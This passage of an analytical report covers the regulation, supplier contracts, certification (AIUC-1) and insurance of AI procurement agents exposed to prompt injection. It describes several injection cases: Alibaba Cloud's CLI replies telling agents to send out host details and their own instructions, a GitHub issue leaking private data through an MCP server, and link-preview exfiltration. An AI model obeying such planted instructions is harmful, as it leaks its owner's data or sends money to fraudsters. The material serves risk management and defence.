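CPS 230 requires a firm to set three board-approved limits for each critical operation: the longest interruption it will accept, the most data it will accept losing, and the minimum service it will maintain while using a fallback. These limits apply once something has gone wrong, whereas risk appetite is the amount of risk the firm accepts in advance.

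Suppose the insurer receives 400 repair invoices each working day. Its board accepts a two-day stoppage and the loss of one day's changes to repairers' records. After the two days, staff must process at least 150 invoices a day. A clerk who needs 15 minutes for each invoice can handle 28 in seven hours, so six clerks can handle 168, which meets the minimum. If the insurer keeps only four clerks because the agent has worked so well, they can handle 112, which is too few. When the insurer calculates how much the agent saves, it should therefore subtract the cost of keeping enough clerks to replace the agent in an emergency.

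The six clerks still leave 232 invoices unpaid each day. Continuity exercises often simulate an outage of a day or two, but Microsoft took about five months to fully fix EchoLeak. Over five months, the insurer would accumulate more than 24,000 unpaid invoices. A better fallback would keep the safest part of the process running. Repairers could enter invoices in a form with fixed fields, and ordinary software could match them to claims without any model reading free text. If 250 invoices a day went through the form, the clerks could handle the other 150.

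A second AI agent is a poor fallback if it reads the same emails, because an attack that works on one model often works on others. It may not help in an ordinary outage either if both products depend on the same AI provider, which is the concentration risk that APRA warns about.

The limit on lost data is the hardest to meet after an attack. An outage has an obvious start, but an agent following a planted instruction could change records for three weeks before anyone notices. If staff make 30 genuine changes to repairers' records each working day, restoring a copy from before the attack would lose about 450 of them. The insurer needs a log that marks every change the agent made, so that staff can reverse those changes and keep the rest.

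APRA expects a credible fallback wherever AI supports a critical operation, and CPS 230 requires a testing programme with an exercise at least once a year. For this agent, an exercise should start with revoking its login, include at least one full day of manual work, and end with staff finding and reversing a planted change.

Disruption tolerances still don't cover the manufacturer's first worry. A fraudulent payment of £150,000 doesn't interrupt anything, and confidential prices can leak while the agent is working normally. Fraud belongs under the firm's risk appetite and payment controls, and leaks mainly under CPS 234. A firm that treated its agent only as a continuity risk would protect itself against the agent stopping but overlook the harm it can do while running.

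### When to tell the supervisor

| Event | Australia | Singapore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fraudster redirects one payment of £150,000 | Probably no report from a large firm, unless the same weakness could have caused material harm | Probably no report under the technology-risk notice |
| The agent sends out many customers' details | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, if the actual or potential effect is material (CPS 234) | Within one hour of discovery, if the effect on operations or customer service is serious enough |
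| The firm stops the agent, and claims payments stay below tolerance | Within 24 hours (CPS 230) | Within one hour, on the same condition |
| The firm finds a material weakness in its security controls that it can't fix in good time | Within 10 business days (CPS 234) | No fixed deadline in the notice |

CPS 230 also sets a 72-hour limit for reporting operational incidents likely to have a material financial effect or impair critical operations. In Singapore, a firm has 14 days after a reportable incident to send the MAS an analysis of the cause. Without complete logs, a firm would find it difficult to trace one instruction through weeks of email and agent memory in that time.

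A sensible reading of the Australian rule on weaknesses considers a firm's controls as a whole. The NCSC says prompt injection may never be fully fixed, so if the rule applied to the model alone, any Australian firm with an exposed agent might have to report it at once. Under the broader reading, the model's weakness isn't material if the payment limit and the clerk's phone call keep the possible harm small, but a firm that relies on the model alone to refuse fraudulent requests probably does have a weakness to report.

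These deadlines start when a firm becomes aware of a problem or discovers it. A firm with poor monitoring could take months to notice an injection. That delay wouldn't breach the reporting deadline, but the firm would have to explain it to a supervisor who expects continuous monitoring.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

In April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk. The old guidance asked banks to validate quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, such as credit scores. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so a US bank has to manage a procurement agent mainly under general rules on operational risk, security and suppliers. British supervisors are closer to APRA. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, requires firms to set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important business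 service, much as CPS 230 does. Its principles on model risk, in effect since May 2024, apply to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates firms' conduct, said in September 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. An insurer in London, like one in Sydney, therefore has to work out how rules about outages and accountability apply to an agent that reads email from strangers.

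## Alibaba Cloud's prompts to customers' agents: risk from suppliers

Financial supervisors hold firms responsible for the AI they buy, but a firm can't see everything its suppliers do. In December 2026 a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese cloud provider, had sent his AI agent instructions to hand over details of his computer and the agent's task. Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it sent such prompts to catch automated abuse and said it would stop.

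### What the developer found

Customers can manage their Alibaba Cloud servers, databases and bills by typing commands into the company's official command-line tool. Alibaba Cloud recommends the tool for AI agents, saying in its documentation that the commands "behave predictably" and that agents can read the results directly.

The developer, who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX, had used the tool normally for about an hour when calls to several services began to fail. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that some calls returned about 7,000 characters of English text instead of the usual answer. The text claimed to come from an "analysis proxy" and told the agent to send the following to a given address:

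- the computer's login name, the email address attached to the developer's code changes, and the location of the project's code
- the computer's public internet address and, if it was a cloud machine, its provider and region
- the agent's name and model, taken from its settings
- the agent's task, operating instructions, limits and tools.

ZengLeiPro sent nothing. There is no public evidence that any agent complied, and Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any data.

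He then checked whether someone had tampered with his copy of the tool. A separate program got the same reply over a connection with a valid Alibaba certificate, but only when the request carried the tool's exact identifying string. IT之家's *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入*, a Chinese news report, adds that changing the version number in that string made the prompt disappear. These tests come from one person's machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the result. But the company's confirmation on 2 December leaves little doubt that the text came from Alibaba Cloud.

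Alibaba Cloud said that frequent calls by an agent had triggered its risk controls. It said it wanted information about the agent's environment to tell malicious automation from ordinary use, and would use the data only for security. It also said that in future it would take such countermeasures only with conclusive evidence of abuse, and would not deliver them as prompts. Frequent calls don't fully explain what happened, because ZengLeiPro also got the prompt in reply to a single request. Alibaba Cloud may have flagged his account after his earlier hour of heavy use, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

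### When the attacker is a supplier

The reply was an attempted indirect prompt injection because it put someone else's instructions in front of an agent working for its owner. The model processes the text the same way whatever Alibaba Cloud's motive was. Replies from suppliers under contract are also untrusted content, because the customer doesn't control what they contain. A valid certificate proves who sent a reply, but it doesn't make its instructions safe to follow.

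Cloud providers have to detect abuse, and an agent that makes thousands of calls can look like an attack. But Alibaba Cloud could have returned a fixed error code and asked the account holder to get in touch. It presumably already knew the account and internet address behind each call. It lacked the information about the agent, which is also what would help an attacker most. Participants in Gray Swan's competition knew which tool call to aim for, and a leaked list of an agent's tools and limits would give a real fraudster much the same advantage.

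If the manufacturer's procurement agent gets a reply like this from its currency service, the program around the model can replace each known error code with the company's own wording and discard the rest. This makes the agent less capable, because agents often use error messages to correct their own mistakes. Blocking unknown web addresses would not help if the address in the prompt belonged to the cloud provider and the manufacturer had already approved it, as it probably would have.

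The manufacturer could also ask for a contract term that forbids the supplier from sending the manufacturer's agents any instructions outside the documented output. Alibaba Cloud made its promise in a social media post, which would be harder to enforce than a contract term.

### Connectors and tool servers

A connector is software that lets an agent use another system. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking language models to tools and data. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server.

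At least three parties can send text to an agent or take data out through a connector. The first is the service's operator, as with Alibaba Cloud's prompts. The second is a stranger who posts content on the service. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* describes an attack, reported by Cisco, in which instructions hidden in a public issue reached an agent through a GitHub MCP server. The agent then leaked data from private projects, although GitHub had written nothing harmful. The third is the publisher of the connector software. The Cisco report also covers a fake package that imitated an email connector and silently copied outgoing messages to an attacker, which required no prompt injection.

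Two products that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. PromptArmor found that messaging apps such as Telegram and Discord could leak data from OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed. According to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw AI Agent Flaws Could Enable Prompt Injection and Data Exfiltration* (2026), a planted instruction makes the agent write a web address containing confidential data, and the messaging app sends the data out when it fetches a preview of the link, even if the user doesn't click it. Link previews are a normal feature, so a review of either product alone could easily miss the problem.

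Access through a connector can also continue after people have forgotten granting it. Alibaba Cloud's *Proxy an OpenAPI MCP server using aliyun mcp-proxy* describes a feature that lets outside AI applications call the customer's cloud services. Someone authorises it by hand the first time, and after that it renews its own access. This is convenient, but it means one developer's approval can become a standing permission. If the manufacturer uses such connectors, its list of them should show who approved each one, what it can reach and when the approval expires.

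### DORA and the American guidance

Companies usually control suppliers through third-party risk management, which runs from the checks before signing to the end of the relationship. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to do much of this since January 2025. In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency published joint guidance on third-party relationships in June 2023. The guidance isn't legally binding, but examiners use it when they review a bank.

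Suppose an insurer in Dublin treats claims as a critical function and uses the procurement product to handle car repairers' invoices, as in the Australian example. The last column of the table below shows what each stage would mean for the insurer's agent.

| Stage | DORA | US guidance of 2023 | The insurer's agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Due diligence | Assess the provider's suitability and security, and the firm's dependence on it | Match the depth of the checks to the risk | Test the whole agent, including its connectors |
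| Contract | Set out services, data locations, incident help and termination rights in writing | Negotiate terms on performance, audits, security, liability and changes | Require notice before the model or tools change |
| Monitoring | For critical functions, secure rights to monitor, inspect and audit | Monitor throughout, and more closely where risk is higher | Receive the logs and repeat the attack tests |
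| Subcontractors | State whether the provider may subcontract, with stricter rules for critical functions | Examine how the provider controls its subcontractors | Find out who runs the model and who stores the emails |
| Exit | For critical functions, keep a tested exit plan and a transition period | Plan for an orderly end to the relationship | Export logs and rules, then revoke every login |

DORA sets two levels of contract rules. The Art of Service's *DORA-Art.30* summarises the terms that every technology contract needs, such as the return of data when the contract ends and help with incidents at no cost or at a price fixed in advance. The audit rights and exit plans in the table apply only to services that support critical or important functions. If the insurer treated its agent as an ordinary office tool, it would have much weaker rights against the supplier.

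A supplier may refuse contract terms that the law requires an insurer to have. In June 2025 a firm told EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, that a critical technology provider wouldn't add DORA terms to their contract unless the firm bought a "regulatory package". EIOPA's *3370* (2025) lists the question as rejected, so the firm got no official answer there. A single complaint doesn't show how common this is, but it suggests asking for the terms before signing, while the supplier still wants the sale.

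EU regulators can also supervise the largest providers directly. They have named 19 critical providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company that only makes AI. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expects one to join the list "sooner rather than later", according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. This supervision deals with risks to the financial system, such as an outage that stops many banks at once, so the insurer would still have to check what its own agent may do.

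Failures at suppliers are common enough to justify the effort. The first annual report under DORA attributed a third of technology failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). Most of these were presumably ordinary faults, so the figure doesn't help estimate the risk of prompt injection.

### Where the rules are unclear

DORA plainly covers the company that hosts the insurer's agent. Springlex's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions*, an annotated copy of the law, defines technology services as digital and data services that a provider supplies "on an ongoing basis", which easily includes a hosted agent. If the vendor rents its model from another company, that company is normally a subcontractor. The insurer remains fully responsible for its own obligations whatever the contract says. Three other situations fit the definition less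 well.

**Silent changes.** For a critical function, the provider must report any development that might materially affect its ability to deliver the agreed service. If the vendor switched to a cheaper version of its model that answered just as fast but followed planted instructions five times as often, it could argue that it had nothing to report because it still met every target for speed and availability. The duty to report is clearer if the vendor replaces the model company, because EU rules on subcontracting behind critical functions (European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025)) require the provider to announce material changes early enough for the firm to object. A new version from the same model company is probably not a change of subcontractor. DORA also requires firms to test and approve changes to their own systems, which the insurer can't do if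 nobody tells it about them.

Suppliers can also change the program around the model without notice. In June 2026 a Reddit user claimed to have found hidden code in Anthropic's Claude Code that checked whether the person using it appeared to be in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code*, the Reddit user said the code had been in the product since April and was not mentioned in the release notes. The claim rests on one person's analysis, but Alibaba banned its staff from using the product. Customers who ask only for notice of new models would not be told about changes like this, so the clause should also cover the agent's software, standing instructions, safeguards and tools.

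**Connectors that staff add.** An employee who links the agent to a personal calendar may accept online terms on the firm's behalf without telling anyone. DORA requires firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, but the people who maintain it can't record a contract they don't know about. It is less clear whether a hobbyist who publishes a free MCP server counts as a provider. The American guidance is broader because it allows for a third-party relationship without a contract or payment.

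The insurer can block new connectors by default, without first settling the legal question, and let staff request them. Someone then has to answer requests promptly, or employees will look for a way round the block.

When a firm runs free open-source software itself, there is often nobody to sign a contract, grant audit rights or report an incident, so DORA's contract rules have little to apply to. The firm has to do the work it would otherwise demand from a vendor. DORA's rules on the firm's own systems still apply, including a requirement to track open-source components in services that support critical functions.

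In March 2026 CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team, warned that attackers can upload malicious "skills", or add-ons, for the OpenClaw agent to the public site where users find them. According to The Hacker News, it advised users to take skills only from trusted sources, switch off automatic updates for them, isolate the agent from the rest of the computer, and keep the agent up to date. This takes staff time every month, which a company should count when comparing a free agent with a paid one.

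### Evidence to ask for

A vendor's answers to a security questionnaire mostly reflect its own view of its security. The manufacturer has no duty under DORA, but it can ask its agent's supplier for the same evidence a bank would ask for.

| Evidence | What to ask for | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive test results | Success rates after one attempt and after many, with the date, model version and safeguards in use | Results for the model alone, or a fixed list of old attacks |
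| Permission list | Every tool and login, and whether each can read, write or send | A description of features instead of permissions |
| Logs | Prompts, tool calls and the raw text that tools return, in a form the customer can export | Only the agent's final answers |
| Notice of changes | Advance warning, and time on the old version while the customer tests the new one | "We continuously improve our service" |
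| Right to test | Written permission and a copy of the agent with no real data | A ban on all security testing |
| Incident notice | A deadline in hours, and a named contact | Notice only after the vendor has confirmed a breach |

A small test can easily miss a low failure rate. An agent that obeys 1% of independent attacks has about a 61% chance of resisting all the attacks in a test of 50, but about a 5% chance in a test of 300. A vendor that reports "no successful attacks" should therefore say how many it tried.

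The length of each test conversation matters too. Cisco's attacks on eight freely downloadable models succeeded up to 92% of the time over many messages, Help Net Security reports. Some of the attacks aimed to make the models produce forbidden content, so the figure doesn't apply to a procurement agent. But a fraudster can write to the agent every week for months, and testing it with single emails won't show how it responds to repeated contact.

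Raw logs helped ZengLeiPro find the source of the strange replies. If his agent had shown him only "the query failed", he would have had little reason to investigate. The manufacturer's raw logs contain suppliers' emails and prices, so it needs to protect them as carefully as the records themselves.

Permission to test matters partly because a test looks like an attack. The manufacturer might send its agent several hundred hostile emails in an afternoon, which could make the agent call other suppliers' services at an unusual rate. Alibaba Cloud says frequent calls triggered its countermeasure. The manufacturer should therefore warn both the agent's vendor and the suppliers behind its connectors, or run the test against imitations of the suppliers' services.

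Customers will find it hard to negotiate notice of flaws that a vendor hasn't fixed, because vendors usually keep these quiet, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. A vendor can still tell customers which feature to switch off without explaining why, but even that gives a skilled attacker a hint. Vendors will probably agree more readily to notify a customer quickly when they have evidence that someone used a flaw against that customer.

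### What vendors pay when an injection succeeds

The standard terms that AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic published for business customers in 2025 were typical of cloud services. With some exceptions, each company limited its liability to roughly what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months and excluded indirect losses such as lost profits. The companies promised to cover customers mainly against intellectual property claims. None promised to repay money that an agent sends to a fraudster after reading a planted instruction. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but those contracts are rarely public.

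If the manufacturer pays £24,000 a year for its procurement agent, such a cap would leave at least £126,000 of a £150,000 fraud uncovered. Recovering even the £24,000 could be difficult, because the manufacturer would have to show that the vendor broke a promise, when the vendor had supplied the service "as is" and the manufacturer had chosen what the agent could do. A contract that names specific safeguards would make the claim easier, because the manufacturer could point to one that the vendor had switched off.

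DORA doesn't set an amount that providers must pay. The American agencies suggest that a bank consider whether a liability cap is proportionate to its possible loss. For the procurement agent, the manufacturer can negotiate a higher cap or reduce the possible loss. A cap of five times the annual fee would be £120,000, still less than the loss from one fraud. The £10,000 limit on payments to a changed account brings the largest loss from one such fraud below even the standard cap, and the manufacturer can set that limit without the vendor's agreement.

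Payment limits do not apply to confidential data. If the agent leaks suppliers' prices, the manufacturer may lose business and recover nothing, because the contract treats that loss as indirect. The contract is more useful before a leak, when it can restrict what the vendor may store, for how long, and which subcontractors can see it.

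## AIUC-1 and insurance exclusions: certifying and transferring the risk

Vendors' liability caps leave customers with most of the loss from a successful injection. A customer can try to pass some of that loss to an insurer, but insurers want evidence about an agent before they cover it. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells a certificate meant to provide that evidence, based on its own standard, AIUC-1.

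### Who wrote the standard and what they sell

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to supply insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). Its founders include Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, former chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The company consulted about 250 heads of security and risk, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*. By September 2026, AIUC had raised another $40 million.

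A vendor gets its agent certified in four steps:

1. An outside auditor, accredited by AIUC, checks the vendor's controls by looking at production code, configuration and logs.
2. AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of test prompts.
3. AIUC reviews both sets of results and issues the certificate.
4. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, and the vendor goes through a reassessment every year.

AIUC therefore writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificate and profits from insurance that depends on it. ISO 42001 spreads these jobs across more organisations. Schellman (2026), the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1, got its ISO 42001 accreditation from ANAB, an American body that didn't write that standard. Zeltser also notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor chooses the auditor and the scope.

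Insurance gives AIUC one reason to be strict, since lenient certificates should lead to claims. But the strength of that incentive depends on AIUC's share of the losses, and the underwriting for at least one certified company comes from Lloyd's, the London insurance market. In its *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, AIUC declares a commercial interest.

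In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' body behind SOC 2, joined AIUC in offering a certification, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026).

### What AIUC-1 requires on prompt injection

The July 2026 release has 51 requirements. Under each one, AIUC lists controls that a vendor "should" have and others that it "may" have. Five requirements are most relevant to the procurement agent.

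| Requirement | Should | May |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B001, outside attack tests | Test for prompt injection at least quarterly and give someone the job of fixing what the tests find | Combine these with ordinary security tests |
| B002, detection | Alert on suspected injections, log them and review the detection rules quarterly | Scan text before it reaches the model |
| B006, unauthorised actions | Restrict the agent to approved services and alert on attempts to reach others | Run it in a sandbox, or check each tool call against a written policy first |
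| D003, unsafe tool calls | Allow only approved tools, check parameters, and cap transactions | Require a person to approve sensitive actions |
| D004, outside tests of tool calls | Test at least quarterly | |

The cap on transactions is the same kind of control as the manufacturer's £10,000 payment limit. But AIUC sets no amount, so a cap of £1 million per payment would also count. Human approval is optional ("may"), so a certified agent could change a supplier's bank account without a clerk seeing the request.

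AIUC-1 has two other important gaps. Requirement C009, which covers users' ability to pause or stop the system, is optional, although the NCSC wants every organisation to be able to halt an agent immediately. None of the 51 requirement statements mentions an agent's memory, although AIUC's submission to the FSB lists manipulation through memory among the things a deployed system should prevent or detect.

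### Who has been certified

ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced its certificate and an insurance policy in February 2026. *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (AIUC, 2026) reports that the company's agents went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. Lovable, a platform for coding agents, followed in August, according to *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026). Fieldguide, whose agents help auditors, also has a certificate. BlackLine announced one in November, and *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) repeats the company's claim to be the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn it. Of the four companies' products, BlackLine's is the closest to the procurement agent.

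Nearly all of these companies are the first in some category, which suggests there are few of them. There are few auditors too. In November, the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) described itself as one of only a few accredited firms. It had carried out its first audit, of the customer-service platform Cresta, while AIUC observed.

### What a certificate does not show

AIUC acknowledges in its submission that a provider's certificate can't by itself show that a customer has configured and controlled an agent properly in its own environment. If the manufacturer bought a certified agent, gave it a login that can edit every vendor record, and switched off the payment limit, the certificate would still be valid.

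AIUC insists in its submission that neither assurance nor certification should imply a guarantee of safety. It is less careful in its publicity. In CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*, Dattani says that auditors can now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy".

A certificate also describes the agent as it was when AIUC last tested it. If the vendor changes the model the day after a quarterly test, AIUC may not attack the new version for three months. Under the standard, a named person at the vendor should approve such a change, but the customer has no part in the decision. The ElevenLabs announcement gives the number of simulations but not the success rate or whether the attacks adapted to the defences. A buyer should ask for both, since defences that stopped nearly every known attack have failed against adaptive ones.

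Nobody knows whether certified agents suffer fewer incidents. Koyejo, the Stanford researcher, conceded that no large study compares incident rates under different frameworks, and he also told Help Net Security that AIUC-1 was "still in its early adoption phase". He says early adopters of such standards report faster purchasing, clearer preparation for audits and easier deployment in regulated industries. These benefits are real, but they are benefits to sales. Koyejo also co-founded Virtue AI, which has published a case study on controls of this type.

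A proper comparison would need far more companies than AIUC has certified. Suppose 2% of uncertified agents suffer a serious injection each year, and certification halves that rate. Researchers would need to follow about 2,300 certified and 2,300 uncertified agents for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

### Which policies might pay

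Insurers used to cover AI mostly by accident, because a policy that never mentions AI may still pay for a loss that an AI system caused. Insurers call this "silent" cover. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), an AIUC report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI classifies more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure as silent and largely unpriced. Some people in the industry say the warnings are overblown and meant to sell new AI policies.

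The table shows how the main types of policy usually work. Wordings vary a good deal, so the manufacturer would have to check its own policies.

| Policy | What it is for | Payment to a fraudster | Leak of suppliers' prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crime | Theft of the company's own money | The most likely to pay, but perhaps only up to a low limit | Usually excluded |
| Cyber | Data breaches, and sometimes payment fraud | Pays if the company bought that section | The most likely to pay |
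| Technology errors and omissions | Claims against a company over services it sells | May pay the vendor's debts to the manufacturer | The same |
| General liability | Claims over injury, property damage, defamation and the like | No, since nobody is suing the manufacturer | Unlikely |

Fenwick, a law firm, says that cyber policies could cover data breaches involving AI and that errors-and-omissions policies could cover software failures. It also says insurers are starting to address AI explicitly in their policies, sometimes to cover it but more often to exclude it. In 2024, for example, the cyber insurer Coalition added wording that treats a security failure caused by AI as an insured event.

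The best-known exclusions took effect in January 2026. They are standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office, which American insurers can choose whether to adopt. Form CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI. The narrower CG 40 48, set out in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes only the personal and advertising part, and a third form deals with products liability. The definition of generative AI, quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes any system trained on data that can create "content or responses", so it applies to the model inside an agent.

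Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), has seen more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use the three forms. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from discussing exclusions to implementing them.

These exclusions hardly affect the manufacturer's two main worries, because general liability insurance would not have covered a fraudulent transfer and probably wouldn't have covered leaked prices. They matter much more to a company whose AI publishes things. Google faces a claim of at least $110 million from a solar company that says Google's AI search summaries defamed it, and a small firm facing a similar claim could now have no cover. The manufacturer should worry more about exclusions in its crime and cyber policies,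 and in its vendor's. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader AI exclusion for professional liability and directors' policies. If the vendor's insurer used something similar, the vendor might be unable to pay a claim.

### Computer fraud, social engineering or an authorised act

Crime policies often distinguish computer fraud, where a criminal uses a computer to take money, from social engineering, where someone deceives an employee into sending it. Insurers usually sell social engineering cover with a much lower limit, and some require the company to have phoned the supplier before paying. An insurer may also argue that neither cover applies because someone with authority made the payment.

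American courts have disagreed over this for years, in cases much like the manufacturer's. In 2018 a federal appeals court ordered an insurer to pay American Tooling Center, a Michigan manufacturer that had sent about $834,000 to a fraudster who emailed new bank details in a supplier's name. The court rejected the insurer's argument that computer fraud meant hacking. In 2016 another appeals court ruled against Apache, an oil company, because it considered the email only incidental to the fraud. The fraudster had also phoned, and an Apache employee had checked the request by calling the number on the fraudster's own letter.

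Aqua Star, a seafood importer, lost its coverage case in 2018 for a different reason. Its policy excluded losses from data entered by "a natural person" with authority to use its computers, and an employee had typed in the fraudster's account number.

No court appears to have ruled on a payment caused by a tricked agent, and all three classifications are arguable:

- **Computer fraud.** The fraudster's text made the manufacturer's own software replace a bank account, with no human deceived at that step. This is closer to hacking than what happened to American Tooling Center, and it seems the best reading. Aqua Star's exclusion wouldn't fit either, since an agent isn't a natural person.
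- **Social engineering.** A member of the finance team released the money in the belief that the account was the supplier's. But some policies require an employee to have relied on a message from an impostor, and this employee saw only the vendor record.
- **An authorised act.** The agent had permission to edit the record and finance had permission to pay. New York's highest court took a similar line in 2015, when it held that "fraudulent entry" into a computer system meant unauthorised access, not false information submitted by authorised users.

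Insurers will probably rewrite these clauses before courts settle the question. A manufacturer renewing its policy could ask the insurer to state in writing that instructions hidden in content an AI agent reads count as computer fraud.

### The procurement agent's two losses

Suppose the manufacturer's crime policy has a limit of £1 million for computer fraud and £50,000 for social engineering. The manufacturer bears the first £25,000 of any loss (the excess). A fraudster's email leads to one payment of £150,000.

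| Classification | Insurer pays | Manufacturer bears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer fraud | £125,000 | £25,000 |
| Social engineering | £50,000 | £100,000 |
| Authorised act | £0 | £150,000 |

Only the first result keeps the loss within the £25,000 a year that the board will accept. With the £10,000 limit on payments to a changed account, the loss is below the excess, so the manufacturer bears £10,000 whatever the lawyers decide. The insurance then matters mainly if the payment limit fails.

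For the leak, suppose the agent sends one supplier's prices to a competitor. The manufacturer spends £40,000 on investigators and lawyers, pays the supplier £60,000 to settle, and loses £200,000 because other suppliers stop offering their best prices. A cyber policy with the same excess might pay £75,000 of the £300,000. The insurer could object that nobody broke in, since the agent was allowed to read the prices and send email. But many cyber policies also cover accidental disclosure, so whether the incident counts as a break-in matters less than it does for the payment. The £200,000 is the larger problem, because insurers rarely pay for lost bargaining power.

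The vendor's insurance may protect the manufacturer less than the vendor's marketing implies. Liability insurance normally pays what the insured company legally owes. If the vendor's contract caps its liability at the £24,000 annual fee, a policy worth millions might pay the manufacturer only £24,000. A buyer offered a certified and insured agent should therefore ask whether the policy pays customers directly, whether it names prompt injection, and whether all the vendor's customers share one limit.

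### Will insurers enforce good controls?

Neely (2026), an adviser on AI governance, argues in *AIUC $40m* that insurers who price the risk of jailbreaks and data leaks discipline companies faster than any framework. "The premium becomes the audit", he writes, adding that no one can deploy an agent that insurers won't cover.

After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, cyber insurers raised premiums and began to insist on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer that had said it used multi-factor authentication but, according to Travelers, mostly didn't. An insurer could treat a payment limit in the same way, so a company that promised one and later removed it would risk losing its cover.

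Insurers learned from years of claims which controls to demand, but they have no comparable record for AI agents. They can hardly offer a fair discount for requiring human approval of changes to bank details if they don't know how many frauds it prevents. AIUC says its tests produce the "empirical risk profile" that insurers need, but insurers also need to know how many attacks to expect and what each will cost, which no test can supply.

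Insurers also face the risk that many customers will have losses at the same time. Say an insurer covers 1,000 companies that use the same agent, for £150,000 each. If each has an independent 1% chance of a loss each year, the insurer expects about ten claims a year, or £1.5 million. If one flaw hits all 1,000 at once, on average once a century, the yearly average is still £1.5 million, but the bad year costs £150 million. EchoLeak was a shared flaw of this type, present for every Copilot customer until Microsoft fixed it. An insurer that can't tell whether losses will be independent or simultaneous will tend to charge too much, set low limits or exclude the risk, none of which rewards a company for better controls.

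As a partial remedy, AIUC has proposed to the FSB that financial firms classify incidents and near misses in a common way, recording the source of each failure, how long it took to detect, and which control prevented or limited the loss. The last item would be the most useful to an insurer, but it is also the one companies are least likely to volunteer, because they have little reason to report a near miss that never became public.

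## The SolarWinds suits: what directors must oversee

When neither the vendor nor the insurer pays for a loss, the company's shareholders bear it, and some may sue the directors to recover the money. Nobody knows whether such a suit over a hijacked AI agent would succeed. In June 2026, lawyers at Akerman wrote in Law360's *Operational AI Washing* that no final Delaware decision had applied directors' duty of oversight to failures in governing AI.

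The best guide so far to what directors must oversee is the litigation over SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their computer networks. Russian hackers hid malicious code in Orion's updates, and the attack affected up to 18,000 customers. SolarWinds learned of it in December 2020, and its shares then fell almost 40%. Like Cline's users, the customers got the harmful code from a supplier they trusted.

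One group of shareholders sued the directors for neglecting security, and lost. Another sued over what SolarWinds had told investors, and the company settled for $26 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its head of security but later dropped the case.

### The duty of oversight

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely set the standard for directors. Directors must act carefully and be loyal to the company. But Delaware lets a company adopt a charter clause that spares its directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross negligence, and SolarWinds had such a clause. Shareholders who wanted money from its directors therefore had to show disloyalty, which includes acting in bad faith.

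Failing to oversee a company can be bad faith. Lawyers call the rule Caremark, after a 1996 case about a health-care company, and shareholders can meet it in two ways:

- The directors made no good-faith effort to set up any system for reporting risks to them.
- The directors had such a system but consciously ignored the problems it revealed, which lawyers call red flags.

Either way, the directors must have known that they were failing in their duty.

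A claim like this belongs to the company, and its board normally decides whether to sue. Shareholders can bypass the board only if at least half the directors couldn't judge the question fairly, for instance because they would probably be liable themselves. The SolarWinds shareholders argued that this was true of eight of the eleven directors. They had to support the argument with specific facts before they could question any witnesses, so they relied partly on internal company records, which Delaware lets shareholders inspect.

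### Why the shareholders lost

In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), the Delaware Court of Chancery was deciding a motion to dismiss, so the judge had to accept the shareholders' specific factual claims as true. After SolarWinds listed its shares in October 2018, two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity. Managers briefed one of them in February 2019 and reported that the company had used its incident process 94 times the year before. The committee planned a follow-up for January 2020 but never held it. The full board did not discuss cybersecurity in the 26 months before the attack.

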